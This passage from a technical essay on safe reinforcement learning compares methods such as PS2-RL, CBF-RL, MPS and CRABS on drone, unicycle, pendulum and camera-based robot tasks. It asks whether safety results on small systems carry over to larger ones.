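The drone task is less demanding for safety than its ten variables suggest. There is a ceiling but no floor, and gravity pulls the drone away from the ceiling. If the drone is at height z and climbing at speed v, it can stay below 3 metres by cutting its thrust, provided that

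$$v^2\le 2g\,(3-z).$$

One metre below the ceiling, the drone can be climbing at up to 4.4 metres per second and gravity can still stop it in time. A simple rule that uses only two of the ten variables could therefore keep the drone safe, though the drone would follow the loop badly. CBF-RL, which could correct only the thrust on this task, was safe in every episode. On Upright, gravity instead pulls the pole towards the limit.

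Yun and colleagues' second version of the task is a better test because it adds walls one metre to either side, so a drone that cuts its thrust can still drift into one. PS2-RL was again safe in all 10,000 episodes, with a position error of 0.74 metres. The number of conditions in the optimisation problem rose from 110 to 312, but training the task policy took only 13% longer.

The larger system also makes it harder to tell how much of the safe region the method has missed. For the unicycle, Yun and colleagues could compare the learned region with the Hamilton-Jacobi result. With a three-second backup, the learned region covered 98.18% of the safe grid points at a speed of 5 metres per second. For the drone, they had only a sample of starting states. The learned backup policy succeeded from 84% of them, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. The other 16% could be irrecoverable, or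 a better backup policy might have succeeded from some of them.

### Practising failure in simulation

The backup policy learns from violations in a simulator. In the first phase of training, each attempt starts in a random state and ends when the system enters the base set or leaves the safe set. An attempt that reaches the base set after N steps earns $\beta^N$, where β is slightly below 1, and a violation earns nothing. The agent therefore learns to avoid violations and to reach the base set quickly.

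This phase lasted 3 million steps for the unicycle and 5 million for the drone. The starting states became harder once the agent had succeeded in about 90% of recent attempts with the unicycle, or 80% with the drone. Yun and colleagues don't report the number of failures, but if each unicycle attempt took 20 steps and one in ten failed, there would have been 15,000.

The drone needed further unsafe practice. Yun and colleagues first trained an ordinary SAC policy, with no safety mechanism, to fly the loop, which goes through the ceiling. They used its flights to choose practice states for the backup policy and its trained network as the starting point for the task policy.

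In the second phase, the correction is active from the first step, so the proof covers training as well as the final policy. However, the 100% figures come only from tests after training.

A developer who knows the equations of motion can simulate the failures using only computing time. Without those equations, the same practice on a real machine would be very destructive, and practice in an inaccurate simulator would violate the proof's main assumption. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how its output changes with its input, could replace explicit equations. The safety conditions would then be approximate and need extra margins. Yun and colleagues leave this approach, uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

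PS2-RL therefore doesn't extend the CRABS result to ten variables, because CRABS had to learn the dynamics while staying safe.

### The same robots through a camera

A task can also become harder when the physical system stays the same but the agent observes it differently. Tomilin and colleagues trained four CRAX methods at the easiest level using camera images instead of direct measurements of the robot and its surroundings. Three had a safety mechanism, and the fourth was PPO, which ignores cost.

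With this training, no method learned a useful policy from images on five of the eight tasks. PPO failed too, so the result doesn't show that the safety mechanisms were at fault.

The other three tasks, in which a simple robot moves around an arena, are more informative about safety. Every method earned less reward from a camera mounted on the robot than from direct measurements, and even less from a camera watching from outside. With the outside camera, no method learned to push a block to its goal. The methods with a safety mechanism also had more trouble staying within the limit on safety violations, so they lost reward without becoming reliably safe.

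Results on the pole tasks can't predict any of this, because their agents observe the angle and speed directly.

### Does failure on a small task matter?

If a method is claimed to avoid every violation in any system that meets its assumptions, one violation on a pendulum that meets them disproves the claim. Limiting the claim to systems with more variables would not make it true, because a larger system can contain the smaller one. For example, a robot could carry a pendulum that must not fall, and the method would have to solve the same problem with other variables added.

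The argument that an agent can't learn about danger from costs alone without a violation also carries over to larger systems, because it depends on what the agent has observed and not on the number of state variables. An agent learning to control a humanoid from costs alone has no more information about its first fall than one learning to balance a pole.

But failure on a small task doesn't mean a method will fail on a particular larger one. MPS had violations in 2.2% of its unicycle episodes and none in 10,000 drone episodes. Yun and colleagues suspect its unicycle violations came from rapid switching between the two policies near the edge of the lane. The unicycle has fewer variables than the drone, but it has limits on both sides and on its heading, while the drone in that comparison had only a ceiling.

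The frequency of failures carries over even less reliably. SAC with the small penalty was safe in 1.8% of episodes on the unicycle and 47.3% on the drone. In the experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, the share of steps with a violation was about 90 times higher on the pendulum than on a humanoid with 376 observed variables. We therefore can't scale up Luo and Ma's figure of at least 80 violating episodes to estimate how often a larger robot would fall.

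The methods' ranking may be more stable. On both of Yun and colleagues' tasks, SAC with the small penalty was the least safe, followed by SAC-Lagrangian and then CPO. This is only one comparison, with two tasks and similar training settings.

### Does success on a small task matter?

A safety result on a small system carries over to a larger one if the reason for it still holds. PS2-RL was safe with both three and ten variables because its proof doesn't depend on the number of variables. A developer with a larger system would have to check the proof's assumptions: known dynamics, a base set that the controller never leaves, and starting states from which the backup policy can return.

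A perfect test record without such a proof is weaker evidence. SAC with the large penalty had no unsafe episodes on the unicycle but a few on the drone. The worst of these exceeded the ceiling by only 4 millimetres, but a developer who needed zero violations could not have relied on the unicycle result.

CRAX shows that results can change even when the robots stay the same. PPOPID met the cost budget on all eight tasks at the easiest level but on only four at the middle level, where most tasks have more hazards or tighter limits. PPOLag went from seven tasks to eight, but it had the highest reward of any safe method on two tasks at the easiest level and on none at the middle level, so its better safety record came with weaker performance. If results can change this much when the same robot gets a harder task, success on a pendulum is little evidence that a method will work on a humanoid.

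CRABS has no proof of safety at any size, and Chen and Flannery's few runs on larger systems didn't show whether it works there.
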